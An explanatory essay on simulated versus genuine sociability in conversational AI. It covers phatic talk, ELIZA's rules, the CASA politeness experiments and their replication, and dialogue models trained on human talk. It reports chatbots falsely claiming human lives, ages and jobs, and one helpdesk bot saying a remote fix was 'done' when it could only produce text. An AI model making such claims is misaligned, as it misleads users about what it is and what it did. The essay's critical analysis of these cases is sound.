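# Simulated and genuine sociability in conversational AI

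## Sociable conduct and how a language model comes to reply

Conversational AI systems are computer programs that exchange messages with people in ordinary language. The best-known early one, ELIZA, dates from 1966 and used hand-written rules. Nearly all current systems run on a language model, which assigns probabilities to the next piece of text given the text so far and writes by sampling from them. People consult these systems about recipes and tax forms, yet much of the output is social, including greetings, condolences, jokes and even first-person anecdotes. Some systems also send messages when nobody has written to them. Whether such conduct is sociability or only resembles it depends on what the word means and how the system produces the text.

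Suppose a user asks an assistant how long to boil an egg for a hard yolk. The assistant says ten minutes, then adds, unprompted, "How's your day going, by the way?"

Sociability here means a disposition to seek, keep up and respond to the company of others. Biologists use the word in nearly the same way. *Sociability Under Anthropogenic Change*, a 2026 review of research on animal behaviour, defines it as an individual's tendency to seek or tolerate non-aggressive association with members of its own species. The review lists it among five commonly distinguished axes of animal personality, along with boldness, activity, exploration and aggressiveness. Personality there means differences in behaviour that persist across time and contexts, so one friendly approach is weak evidence that an animal is sociable. One friendly line from an assistant is even weaker evidence, because friendly words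 can appear without any such disposition, as they do on a greeting card. Producing the words is a social skill, which is distinct from the disposition. A shy person may be very sociable but have little of the skill, and a tired telephone salesman may have the skill but little wish for company.

The word "unprompted" also covers two different events. A system may speak when nobody has addressed it, as when an app sends a message to someone who has not opened it all day. Or it may reply to a person and include something the person did not request. The question about the user's day seems to be of the second kind. The reply is still on topic, because ten minutes is relevant to what the user said about the egg.

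### What a question about someone's day does

The question is odd as a request for information, since nothing in the task depends on the answer. Such talk is usually called "phatic communion", a term from a 1923 essay by Malinowski, an anthropologist who had studied the Trobriand Islanders. The essay, reprinted in *Magic Science and Religion and Other Essays* (Malinowski, 1948), contrasts the speech of fishermen closing a net, which directs their actions, with idle talk round a village fire, which does not. In the fireside talk, he wrote, "ties of union are created by a mere exchange of words". Remarks on the weather and inquiries about health are also phatic communion, in a European drawing room as much as in a village, and what the words mean hardly matters. Malinowski attributed the habit to a general human wish for company and to the unease people feel when they face each other in silence.

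Two of his observations matter for machines. He thought the sympathy in such phrases was openly spurious on one side, so a greeting can work even when the speaker has no real concern. He also noticed that the speaker enjoys the talk more than the listener, who waits somewhat impatiently for a turn, and that changing roles makes the exchange reciprocal. An assistant can ask about the user's day, but it has no day of its own to describe when its turn comes.

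Phatic talk is meant to make contact rather than convey information. In *The Phatic Communication and Communion*, Zuckerman distinguishes contact that makes a social bond from contact that keeps a channel open. Asking "Are you still there?" on a bad telephone line keeps the channel open without making a bond. The question about the user's day might do no more than that if its only effect is to get another message.

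Grice's *Logic and Conversation* (1975) treats talk as a cooperative activity in which each contribution should suit the accepted purpose of the exchange at that stage. One of its maxims is "Be relevant". Grice gave the example of someone mixing a cake, who does not expect a helper to hand over a good book, or even an oven cloth, though the cloth may be welcome later. By that standard, the assistant's question about the day does not belong in an exchange about eggs. But Grice allowed the purpose of a conversation to change, though he found legitimate changes of subject exceedingly difficult to account for. He described chat over a garden wall as having a second-order common aim, in which each party goes along for a while with whatever interests the other. The question is relevant if the egg exchange has become a chat, but that requires both parties to accept the new direction, and so far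 the assistant has only proposed it. Grice treated "Be polite" as a separate social maxim, so a remark can be both polite and irrelevant.

Conversation analysts, who work from recordings of natural talk, describe the proposal more exactly. In *Opening up Closings* (1973), Schegloff and Sacks defined the adjacency pair as two adjacent utterances by different speakers, the first of which calls for a second of a matching type. A question calls for an answer, a greeting for a greeting, and an offer for acceptance or refusal. Once a speaker has produced a recognisable first part, that speaker should stop and the other should supply the second. Unlike a single utterance, the pair lets the second speaker show that he has understood what the first wanted and is willing to go along with it, and lets the first speaker check this in the reply.

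The question about the egg and its answer make a complete pair, so the conversation could have ended there. The line about the day opens a new pair, which the user is expected to complete. If nobody speaks now, the silence will be taken as the user's failure to reply. Schegloff and Sacks also held that people constantly ask "why that now" about an utterance, and that its place in the sequence often determines what it is. The same words from a colleague by the kettle would not be puzzling in this way.

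Suppose the user does reply, and writes that the boiler broke at six this morning. What should happen next is the subject of work by the psychologists Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, who used a large corpus of secretly taped British conversations. In their model a speaker has not contributed anything merely by uttering a sentence. Speaker and partner must both come to believe that the partner has understood well enough for current purposes. The partner can give five kinds of evidence, which they ranked roughly from weakest to strongest:

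- continued attention
- starting on a relevant next contribution
- an acknowledgement such as "uh huh"
- a demonstration of understanding, for instance a paraphrase
- a word-for-word repetition

In one of Clark and Schaefer's recordings, a man asks the name of a schoolboy whom another speaker has just mentioned. The other speaker keeps talking about different pupils, and the man does not pursue the question. Clark and Schaefer counted his question as a failed contribution because a contribution succeeds only if the next turn is relevant to it.

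Uptake here means that a later turn shows an earlier turn was received and made a difference. If a user mentions trouble with their boiler, "Sorry about the boiler. Is the stove working, at least?" shows uptake, but "Lovely! Would you like some egg recipes?" does not, despite its cheerful tone.

What successful contributions build up is common ground. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, defined it as everything that people in a group know, believe, perceive or assume and also take themselves to have in common. One of his formal versions refers to itself on purpose. A proposition *p* belongs to a group's common ground exactly when the following statement, labelled x, is true:

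x: everyone in the group has the information that *p*, and also the information that x is true.

The loop is there because matching beliefs are not enough. Two friends may each expect to meet at the British Museum at noon, but they have an appointment only if each also believes that both of them expect this. Clark distinguished communal common ground, which strangers share because they speak the same language or practise the same trade, from personal common ground, which comes from experiences particular people have shared. He noted that chatbots have no siblings or home towns to draw on, and this limits personal common ground. People appear to cope by pretending that the system is a real partner of a non-standard type. This claim about users does not settle what the system itself contributes.

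### How the reply gets written

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a context *c*, meaning all the text so far, the probability of a reply made up of the tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₙ is a product:

P(*w*₁ … *w*ₙ | *c*) = P(*w*₁ | *c*) × P(*w*₂ | *c*, *w*₁) × … × P(*w*ₙ | *c*, *w*₁ … *w*ₙ₋₁)

The surrounding program samples one token, adds it to the context and runs the model again for the next. One of the available tokens ends the turn. After "ten minutes", the model gives that token some probability and divides the rest among tokens that continue the reply. If the program samples one of these, the reply can go on to include the question about the day.

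Developers set these probabilities in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next in an enormous collection of text. The resulting model will continue any document, and if the document is a dialogue, it will write both sides. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it further on example replies, from which it learns the assistant's part, including when to stop. In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, a scoring process gives each one a number, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The scores may come from people, from another model that predicts people's preferences, or from an automatic check. A score often covers a whole reply, so training can make a phrase more likely because it regularly appears in good replies, even if it didn't make them better.

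After training, the company that runs the assistant usually adds a system prompt, a set of instructions that comes before the conversation and that the user normally does not see. The prompt changes the model's context but not its parameters. The persona, the character the user meets, results from the training, the system prompt and the conversation.

### Four places a habit can come from

Training text is the obvious source of a language model's questions about how a user's day is going. People ask each other this in letters, forum threads and customer-service chats, often just after the business is done, and a model that predicts such text well will give the question some probability at the same point. The fine-tuning examples may have the same effect if the people who wrote them liked to end on a friendly note.

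Training on reward can make a rare habit common. In one widely used set-up, training maximises the score minus a penalty for drifting away from the earlier model. Ideally, the new probability of a reply is then proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(*r*/β), where *r* is the reply's score and β sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose 5% of answers about eggs used to end with a friendly question, those answers score one point higher than otherwise similar ones, and β is 0.5. The odds of the friendly ending rise by a factor of e², about 7.4, and its share goes from 5% to 28%. Real training only approximates this ideal. The assistant can still come to ask about people's days because raters mildly preferred replies that did, without anyone deciding that it should.

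Instructions are the most direct source of sociable conduct. A system prompt might tell the model to be warm and take an interest in the user, and the model would then ask the question. *More than Chit-Chat* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2024) gives some evidence of how far a prompt can counteract training. It begins with an imagined care home where a resident asks a robot how it would spend a sunny weekend, and the robot replies with a weather forecast that includes temperatures. In the study, three volunteers held 150 small-talk conversations with ChatGPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and LLaMA-2, each under the system prompt "You are a friendly companion who engages in casual, small talk conversation."

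Two raters scored the 1,547 responses without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. On a five-point scale of wordiness, the models averaged 4.55 and the people 1.23. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.37 for giving information and the people 0.01. For drawing the other person out, as the question about the day does, the models scored 0.16 and the people 0.40. The models also grew wordier and more informative as the conversations went on. The study had only three volunteers, and its models are now several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants. They do show that an instruction to be companionable can leave a trained habit of helpfulness largely in place. Ramnauth and colleagues concluded that a fixed prompt was inadequate for small talk, and added another instance of GPT to monitor the conversation and generate feedback.

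The remaining source is the scheduler, an ordinary program outside the model that decides when to run it. In most chat products the scheduler runs the model once for each message from the user, but a developer can also have it run the model every 30 minutes, or whenever a post has no reply. In the egg exchange, the scheduler might have waited twenty seconds after the answer, found no new message, and run the model again with an instruction to restart the conversation. On the user's screen, the result would look the same as a single reply with a friendly ending, but the system would have spoken without being addressed, because of a timer that somebody set. A model cannot speak unless it is running, so whenever a system speaks first, something has started the model. Some programs let the model's output set the next timer, which makes it harder to separate the scheduler's role from the model's.

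The sources of a model's sociable conduct combine. A developer can often separate them by changing one thing at a time, such as removing the system prompt or comparing versions of the model from before and after reinforcement learning, and by checking the log to see when the model ran. Users usually can't do any of this.

### Five tests

A habit can be genuine even when its source is known. Grice's explanation of why people cooperate in conversation, which he called "dull", was that they learn to as children and never lose the habit. Whether conduct is sociable depends more on how it affects the interaction between the parties than on where it came from, and five questions help to assess this.

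1. *Is the utterance addressed to someone?* A lift that announces the third floor does so for whoever is inside. The line about the day is addressed to the user in form, but if every user gets it after every answer it is closer to the lift.
2. *Does it take up what was said?* The opening question takes up nothing about the egg. The reply to the news about the boiler is the better place to look.
3. *Is contact returned?* Each party has to respond to the other, and the roles have to change. In studies of networks, reciprocity is the share of interacting pairs in which each party has replied to the other.
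4. *Does the system change through contact?* During a conversation the growing transcript alters what the model writes. Once the conversation ends the parameters are as they were, unless the developer trains on the log, and a later conversation starts without the boiler unless the product has stored a note of it.
5. *Can it answer for what it says?* Clark and Schaefer observed that the person who asks a question is held responsible for asking it. If the assistant adds that its own day has been hectic, the user may reasonably ask with what. A system passes to the extent that it can back up the claim, or withdraw it and not make it again in the next message.

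A system can pass some of these tests and fail others, and most of them allow for degrees. Applying them requires only transcripts and records of how the system ran, and none of them detects experience or feeling. People disagree about whether sociability also requires an inner life. Many think even conversation requires one, because it takes understanding and the ability to recognise someone else as a conversation partner. *Conversing with a Conversational Agent* (2026) counters that a computer doing multiplication really calculates, and asks why conversation should be different.

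## ELIZA and the politeness experiments

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. IEEE Spectrum's *Why People Demanded Privacy to Confide in the World's First Chatbot* describes it as the first program designed explicitly for interaction with people. ELIZA was not trained on text or with rewards, so its social behaviour came almost entirely from instructions a person wrote, and anyone can trace a kind remark to the line that produced it. Weizenbaum (1966) wrote in *ELIZA* that such a program's "magic crumbles away" once someone explains it plainly enough. He explained his method in detail because he wanted readers to stop marvelling at the program.

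A user sat at a typewriter linked to a large shared computer, typed a statement and pressed the carriage return twice. ELIZA then typed one reply and stopped. Apart from an opening request to state a problem, it ran only after the user had written something, so the user in effect controlled when it replied.

### How ELIZA made a reply

Weizenbaum kept the rules in a script, a data file separate from the program, so the same program could converse in Welsh or German with other scripts. The famous script makes the program respond roughly like a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who encouraged therapists to reflect a client's words back.

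A script consists mainly of keywords. A keyword can have a rank, and it usually has a list of decomposition rules, which are patterns for cutting a sentence into parts. Each pattern has its own list of reassembly rules, which are templates for building a reply from the parts. Weizenbaum explained the idea by imagining a foreigner with a good ear and very little English. The foreigner hears "It seems that you hate me" but understands only "you" and "me". The matching pattern is

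(0 YOU 0 ME)

where each 0 stands for any number of words. It cuts the sentence into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule is

(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU)

where 3 stands for the third part. The reply is "What makes you think I hate you". Nothing in the rule depends on what "hate" means, and "You blorb me" would get "What makes you think I blorb you".

The psychotherapist script that Weizenbaum printed as an appendix takes a slightly longer route to the same reply:

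1. The program reads the sentence from left to right and swaps the pronouns as it goes, which gives "It seems that I hate you".
2. It looks up each original word in its dictionary of keywords. "You" is the only word here that has rules of its own.
3. It tries the patterns for "you" in order. The first two need "I remind you of" or "I are" (the swapped form of "you are"), and they fail. The third, (0 I 0 YOU), fits.
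4. This pattern has seven templates, which the program uses in rotation. The first gives "Why do you think I hate you". "What makes you think I hate you" is the third, so it appears only when a sentence of this form comes up for the third time.

The rotation makes repetition less obvious. If a sentence contains several keywords, their ranks decide which one the program uses. Weizenbaum's example was "I know everybody laughed at me". If the program used "I", it might answer "You say you know everybody laughed at you". But "everybody" has a higher rank, so the program can ask "Who in particular are you thinking of". Weizenbaum reasoned that people who say "everybody" often mean somebody specific, so he wrote some knowledge of people into the script.

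Condolences work the same way. In the sample conversation at the start of the paper, the user writes that their boyfriend says they are depressed much of the time, and ELIZA answers "I am sorry to hear you are depressed". The rule for this reply matches "I am" followed at any distance by "sad", "unhappy", "depressed" or "sick". When the user then writes "I am unhappy", the same rule uses its second template, "Do you think coming here will help you not to be unhappy". If the user had begun with "I am sick of waiting", the script would have produced "I am sorry to hear you are sick".

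ELIZA could say that it was sorry, but its script had no way to support the claim or take it back. If a user typed "Are you really sorry", the printed rules would produce "Why are you interested in whether I am really sorry or not", though a therapist might well have given the same answer.

### When no keyword matched

For messages without a keyword, the script has an entry called NONE with four stock remarks, including "Please go on" and "What does that suggest to you". Weizenbaum called such remarks content-free, and they do little except keep the conversation going.

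The other device, MEMORY, is cleverer. Whenever "my" is the highest-ranking keyword in a message, the program picks one of four templates at random, builds an extra sentence from the message and puts it in a queue. Later, if a message contains no keyword and a counter is in the right state, the program prints and deletes the oldest sentence in the queue.

The sample conversation ends with an example. In their third message, the user says "my boyfriend made me come here". They later say that their father is afraid of everybody, and ELIZA asks what else comes to mind about him. The user answers "Bullies", twelve messages after mentioning the boyfriend. ELIZA then asks whether that has "anything to do with the fact that your boyfriend made you come here". The program printed this because "bullies" was not in its dictionary and the sentence about the boyfriend was stored in the queue. Any other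 word missing from the dictionary would have had the same effect, but the reply reads like a therapist's insight, linking a father who fears bullies to a boyfriend who behaves like one.

This complicates the test of uptake. The earlier message was received and changed a later turn, and the reply repeats the user's own words, which Clark and Schaefer ranked as the strongest evidence of understanding. Yet the reply takes up nothing in the message it answers. It is off topic but looks like a connection, and the change of subject looks like interest. Schegloff and Sacks observed that people constantly ask "why that now", which helps explain the effect. The user asks this about the reply and finds a reason, although the program had no such reason.

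### What users supplied

Weizenbaum chose a psychiatric interview because it is one of the few kinds of two-person conversation in which one party can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that the speaker makes this assumption, and that it preserves the speaker's sense of being heard and understood, whether or not they are. The speaker then credits their partner with background knowledge and insight that the speaker has also supplied.

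Weizenbaum thought this generosity had limits. A strange reply may even improve the speaker's opinion of the partner for a while, because the speaker thinks up a subtle reason for it. But when the reasons become too elaborate or contradict each other, the speaker may decide that the partner is not so clever after all.

Weizenbaum reported that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he gave no numbers and did not describe how anyone had tried to convince them. Others wanted privacy with the program, and in a much-repeated story, Weizenbaum's secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the logs of the conversations. This is only an anecdote, but it is more revealing than a case of mistaken identity, because she worked for him and can hardly have taken a program he had written for a person.

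Weizenbaum wrote that ELIZA showed "how easy it is to create and maintain the illusion of understanding", and he feared that people who base decisions on computer output might likewise credit it with judgement. He thought the crucial test of understanding was whether one can draw valid conclusions from what one hears. This test is stricter than the standard some philosophers set for conversation, which requires only exchange. ELIZA could not pass it because it discarded nearly everything users typed.

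He suggested that a better program would slowly build a model of the person. If a user said that he was not married and later mentioned his wife, the program should tentatively infer that he was widowed or divorced. It would also have to reveal its misunderstandings, whereas one of ELIZA's main objectives so far had been to conceal them.

### Are people polite to computers?

Some of ELIZA's users may have thought that a person was typing. Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University studied how people treat a computer when they know it is one. Their best-known experiment appeared in a 1994 conference paper, and *Are people polite to computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) described it at greater length. When a cook asks how the soup was, a guest usually gives a kinder answer than he would give to another guest. The experiment tested whether people extend this habit to computers.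 If they do, they should rate a computer more kindly when that same computer asks for the rating.

Thirty Stanford undergraduates each worked through a computer lesson of 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. The students believed that the computer chose the facts to suit their knowledge, but everyone got the same 20 in the same order. The computer then gave a test of 12 multiple-choice questions and told every student that they had answered the same eight correctly. It also praised its own teaching, with lines such as "this computer performed extremely well", to make clear what a polite answer would be.

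Finally, the students rated the computer's performance on 21 items, using adjectives such as "competent", "friendly" and "fair". Ten answered on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. The researchers had removed most things that might invite social treatment. The computer had no face or voice, called itself "this computer" rather than "I", and never used a student's name.

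Students who rated a computer on that same computer gave it an average of 5.6 on an index out of ten, while those who rated it on another computer gave it 4.5. Ratings on the same computer also varied less from student to student, with an average spread of 2.0 points per item against 2.5. Nass and colleagues took this as a sign of white lies, since honest opinions tend to differ more. Ratings on paper were also lower than those on the same computer, but Nass and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison is weaker because paper differs from a screen in other ways. A second study, with a computer that spoke, found the same pattern.

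The two-computer comparison has its own weakness. Students in one group moved to a computer in another room, and the short break might itself have lowered their opinion of the lesson. The groups were also very small. With ten people in each, the reported difference is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a politeness that the participants denied.

### From one experiment to a theory

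The theory built on such results is called "computers are social actors", or CASA. Reeves and Nass stated it most strongly in *The Media Equation* (1996): "All people automatically and unconsciously respond socially and naturally to media." They based this on 35 studies, which covered politeness, flattery by computers, the personalities of cartoon characters and responses to moving pictures. They reported that children, business people and technology experts all showed the effect, and that knowing media are not people did not remove it.

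Reeves and Nass's explanation was that brains evolved to respond at once, without needing to check, because for nearly all of human history anything that behaved socially was a person. They illustrated this with a story about a hearing in the US Congress, where the entertainer Shari Lewis gave evidence with her hand puppet, Lamb Chop. After the puppet made a statement about television violence, a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with it. Reeves and Nass acknowledged that people can correct themselves, but said this takes effort and tends to fail when people are tired or busy.

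CASA differs from the more familiar idea that people anthropomorphise machines, or believe they have human qualities. A student can rate a computer kindly without believing it has feelings to hurt. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) argued that anthropomorphism could not explain the results. They described politeness and reciprocity as overlearned behaviours, habits so well practised that people carry them out without deciding to. The secretary's wish for privacy might also fit this account, but a simpler explanation is that a person really could read the logs.

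The strong form of the theory holds that the response comes from an evolutionarily old brain and that experience makes no difference. It therefore makes the risky prediction that the response will still appear thirty years later with the same kind of machine.

### The replication

Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested this prediction in what she described as the first direct replication. She reused the published lesson, test and instructions, including the computer's praise of itself, but left out the paper condition. She deliberately used an ordinary desktop computer. Her 132 participants came from a university pool in the Netherlands and averaged 22.7 years old. Of these, 74 rated the lesson on the same computer and 58 on an identical one next door.

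| | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating, original | 5.6 | 4.5 |
| Average rating, replication | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| Spread of answers per item, original | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Spread of answers per item, replication | 2.2 | 2.1 |

The difference had disappeared. A sample of this size cannot rule out a small politeness effect, but it makes an effect larger than about a third of a standard deviation unlikely. The original effect was several times that size.

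Heyselaar thought the explanation was novelty. The original students used computers every day, but mostly for e-mail and word processing, so a computer that taught them and commented on their answers was new to them. She argued that people respond socially to a technology while it is emerging and stop once they are used to it. She cited an experiment in which people talked to a chatbot over three weeks and rated it lower on intimacy and likability with each conversation. She also sorted earlier studies by how novel the technology was. A talking navigation system in 2005 and the voice assistant Alexa had produced social responses, whereas a text-based chatbot in 2003 and robots in 2021 had not. If she is right, people will stop responding socially to today's chatbots within a generation.

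The sorting is not very convincing. It came after the results were known, and it is hard to see why a text chatbot counted as old in 2003 if Alexa still counted as new around 2020. The simplest alternative is that the original effect was much smaller than it looked, or never existed. When small experiments find an effect, they often overestimate its size.

Heyselaar raised another possibility. People now expect computers to share data through the internet, so her participants may have assumed that the first computer would see what they typed into the second, and been polite to both. There is some support for this, because both her groups resemble the original same-computer group in their average ratings and in the spread of their answers, and neither resembles the group that was supposed to be frank. But Dutch students in 2022 may simply have liked the lesson more than Stanford students did,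 and a comparison across decades and countries cannot show which explanation is right. Adding a group that answered on paper in another room might have helped, since participants would not expect the computer to read their answers.

The preprint *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* found no effect among adults aged 18 to 29, but did find one among older people, particularly those aged 43 to 51. This result fits better if people keep habits they formed when computers were new than if social responses wear off with exposure. If they wore off, the older group should show a weaker effect, because they have used computers for longer.

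### Tests with language models

Under Heyselaar's explanation, the effect could return with newer technology. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* (2026) predicts that it will, because chatbots are still emerging and give richer social cues than a desktop computer did. The paper does not test this prediction, and nobody appears to have published the same-computer experiment with a language model. The experiment would be hard to design. If an assistant asks users to rate its help, the neutral interviewer must be separate from it, but another window may run the same model and draw on the same stored notes. This would make the problem of shared data worse than it was in 2022.

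Related experiments suggest that people's beliefs matter more than the strong theory allows. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert et al., 2026) compared first encounters with people and with text from a language model. The model's text created more closeness, but only when it was labelled as written by a human. People may still have felt some closeness to text labelled as AI, but a response that ignores what people know should not depend so much on a label. Similarly, Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) had earlier found that participants deferred more to an interviewer presented as human, and tried harder to engage or appease it, than to one presented as a computer.

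Politeness to AI also seems to fade during a conversation, and faster than it does between people. *Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites work by Lazebnik and colleagues (2025) that found this pattern, and an earlier finding that people speak more directly to AI and save softer phrasing for humans. Users still judge polite systems more trustworthy, so they seem to value politeness even though they do not always return it.

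Other studies find modest or partial social responses. In *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses*, Klein (2025) combined 142 papers and 41,642 participants in a meta-analysis of whether making a text chatbot more human-like changes how users respond to it. The overall effect was small. This effect measures what extra human-like cues add, and a chatbot without them might already draw a social response simply by using language.

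*Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act* (2026) examined people's sense of agency (the feeling of being the author of an action) when they told a computer to do something. Their immediate feelings fitted Reeves and Nass's account, but the paper notes that people do not carry over to computers everything from their dealings with other people.

*The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) accepts Heyselaar's result as a corrective and proposes the narrower question of which configurations of a computer make it a social actor again. The answer may also depend on the user. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) points out that some people become attached to companion apps while others treat a chatbot purely as a tool, and that the same person may respond differently at different times. It adds that the classic experiments typically used a single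 session with a computer that followed fixed rules. A chatbot that stores notes about its user may behave quite differently by the five-hundredth conversation, partly because of what that user has told it.

No study has shown the effect returning in the form Nass described. People respond socially to language models, sometimes strongly, but the response varies too much with the label, the length of the conversation and the individual user to be automatic and universal.

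### What a polite answer measures

The replication makes it unusually clear that a person's social response is a fact about that person. Heyselaar's tutoring program did essentially what the original had done, yet the difference in ratings disappeared. If the ratings had measured something social in the program, the difference should have appeared again. Kleinert and colleagues' finding that a label changed how people responded to a model's text supports the same conclusion.

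Reeves and Nass knew they were studying people. They advised readers to worry less about whether media are the same as their real-world counterparts than about whether people perceive them as the same, because perception alone can change behaviour. This is sensible advice for designing a tutoring program or studying its users. But neither users' perceptions of a machine nor their rudeness to it can establish whether it is sociable.

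Finding out what the machine is doing requires examining how it works. This is easy in the politeness experiment, because the program gave every student the same facts, marks and praise of its own teaching, and it printed all of them before the students gave their ratings.

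## Chatbots trained on human talk that claimed human lives

When ELIZA printed that it was sorry, anyone with the script could find the line that produced the apology. A model trained on human dialogue has no such line, because it learns greetings, goodbyes and sympathy by predicting what people say next. It learns to talk about weekends, jobs and relatives the same way.

Suppose the question "What did you do this weekend?" occurs 100 times in the training data. In 80 cases the answer describes an outing, in 12 it is "Not much", and in 8 it is something else. Training pushes the model towards these proportions, so a well-trained model puts about 80% of its probability on outings. The calculation does not depend on who is answering. The people who wrote that they went to the lake had presumably been there, but the model writes the same sentence because answers like it usually follow the question.

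### Predicting the next line

*A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) gave an early demonstration of a chatbot talking as if it had a human life. The model was a recurrent neural network, which reads a message one token at a time, keeps a running numerical summary of it, and then writes a reply one token at a time. Vinyals and Le trained it only to predict the next turn and gave it no rules about greetings or questions. One version learned from a computer helpdesk's chat logs, and another from 62 million sentences of film subtitles. The subtitle files did not mark who was speaking, so Vinyals and Le treated each line as a reply to the one before, though the same character sometimes spoke both.

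The helpdesk version learned the courtesies of technical support. It opened with "hi", asked whether it could help with anything else, and wished one user a nice night. It had learned adjacency pairs from examples, since "bye" usually follows "bye". It had also learned to report work. In a session about a crashing browser, it wrote that it would try connecting to the user's machine, and its next message was "its done", although, unlike a technician, it could only produce text.

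The subtitle version gave its name as Julia and its date of birth as 20 July 1977. It claimed to be a woman from "out in the boonies". It said it was a lawyer when the tester asked "what is your job?", but a doctor when asked "what do you do?" Vinyals and Le considered this lack of a consistent personality a serious drawback, though they expected it from such a simple model.

Each answer is a plausible guess at what a film character would say. A real person's answers are consistent because they come from one life, while these came from the lines of many characters. A larger model that can take in more of the conversation is more consistent, because after writing "lawyer" it predicts the sort of thing lawyers write. Its answers are still invented, but this is harder to notice.

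Vinyals and Le also acknowledged that predicting the next line does not capture what people are trying to achieve when they talk, which usually takes more than one turn and involves exchanging information. Someone who asks about a friend's weekend may want to know whether the friend has recovered from flu, but a model can learn the form of the question and answer without any interest in the friend's health.

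### The reply that fits anything

Models of this kind also had the nearly opposite fault of saying very little. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained one on film subtitles and found that four stock phrases made up 32% of its replies. Two began with "I don't know", another called something a bad idea, and the last was "Oh my god". Yet only 0.45% of the sentences in the training data contained "I don't know".

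In the weekend example, if the 80 outings are all worded differently, each answer has a probability of about 1%, while "Not much" has 12%. A program that picks the most probable reply will choose "Not much" every time, even though an outing of some kind is far more likely. *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) explains that this happens because dull replies are more alike than interesting ones.

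The remedy that Li and colleagues proposed is to mark down replies that would be likely after any message at all. For a message *S* and a possible reply *T*, the score is

log p(*T*|*S*) − λ log p(*T*)

Here p(*T*|*S*) is the probability of the reply after this message, p(*T*) is its probability whatever the message was, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a user writes that the boiler has broken, and λ is 0.5. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms, two candidate replies compare like this:

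| Reply | Probability after this message | Probability after any message | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know." | 0.02 | 0.01 | −3.91 + 2.30 = −1.61 |
| "Is the pilot light still on?" | 0.01 | 0.0001 | −4.61 + 4.61 = 0 |

"I don't know" is twice as likely a reply as the question about the pilot light, so it would be chosen on probability alone. But the message about the boiler makes "I don't know" only twice as likely as usual, while making the question a hundred times as likely. With these numbers, the question is chosen whenever λ is above about 0.15.

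Bayes' theorem gives another way to write the score. Apart from a term that is the same for every reply, it equals

(1 − λ) log p(*T*|*S*) + λ log p(*S*|*T*)

The second part measures how well one could guess the message from the reply. Someone who overhears the question about the pilot light can guess that the conversation is about a boiler, but couldn't guess the topic from "I don't know." Within a single exchange, this is close to a numerical measure of uptake.

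Li and colleagues trained their model in the ordinary way and used the formula only to choose between replies. The penalty fell on fluent wording as well as dull wording, which at first produced ungrammatical sentences, so they limited it to the opening words of a reply. In a second version, the model wrote a long list of candidate replies, which they re-ranked using another model trained to predict messages from replies. On the subtitles, the best version more than tripled the variety of words. On Twitter conversations, crowdworkers preferred the re-ranked replies to the originals by a modest margin, but their instructions had told them to favour specific replies, which partly explains the preference.

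The remedy also led the model to give false answers about itself, which matters more here. The original model's top answer when asked its name was "I don't know", while the new method's list began with "Blue!" and "Peter". When asked its age, the new model offered "Twenty-eight". These replies are livelier than "I don't know", but less accurate for a program that has no age.

Current chatbots usually get variety by sampling from the probabilities instead of searching for the single most likely reply. Li and colleagues considered sampling but thought it better to find the right objective than to add noise to the wrong one. Sampling makes replies much less dull, but it also produces replies about outings, which together hold 80% of the probability.

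### Sentences only a person could truthfully say

In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) surveyed people to estimate how much of the training material consists of things a machine could not truthfully say. They took 100 two-turn exchanges from each of nine sources that developers use to build or test dialogue systems. The survey attributed one turn to "you" and the other to "Robot R".

The researchers recruited raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They described R to some raters as a futuristic, friendly humanoid robot, and to others as a chatbot from the year 2027 that ran on phones and smart speakers. Raters used a five-point scale to judge whether R could truthfully say its line and whether they would be comfortable hearing it. The raters also answered both questions about a human speaker. A line counted as possible if its average and median ratings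 were both at least three. After removing careless surveys, the researchers had scores for 880 exchanges.

| Source | What the lines are | Share judged impossible for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| PersonaChat personas | Short self-descriptions for people to play | About half |
| Blender | A chatbot's replies to people | About a third |
| Blender 2 | A chatbot's replies to "are you a robot?" and similar questions | About a third |
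| Multi-Session Chat | Paid strangers getting to know each other | About 30% |
| Reddit | Posts on 100 busy forums | About 20% |
| Wizard of Wikipedia | Chat based on an encyclopedia article | About 14% |
| Empathetic Dialogues | The listener's side of a personal conversation | About 10% |
| Persuasion for Good | One side of an appeal for charity | About 10% |
| MultiWOZ | Restaurant bookings and similar tasks | Almost none |

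People wrote seven of these nine sources. A line about a daughter's favourite pizza is ordinary from a parent but becomes false when a model repeats it. A later paper, *Mirages. On Anthropomorphism in Dialogue Systems* (Abercrombie, Cercas Curry and colleagues, 2023), reported the 20 to 30% as the output of nine systems, but only the two Blender sources were chatbot output. Blender's developers had trained it on a mixture much like several of the other sources, so its rate of about a third is roughly what one would expect from imitation.

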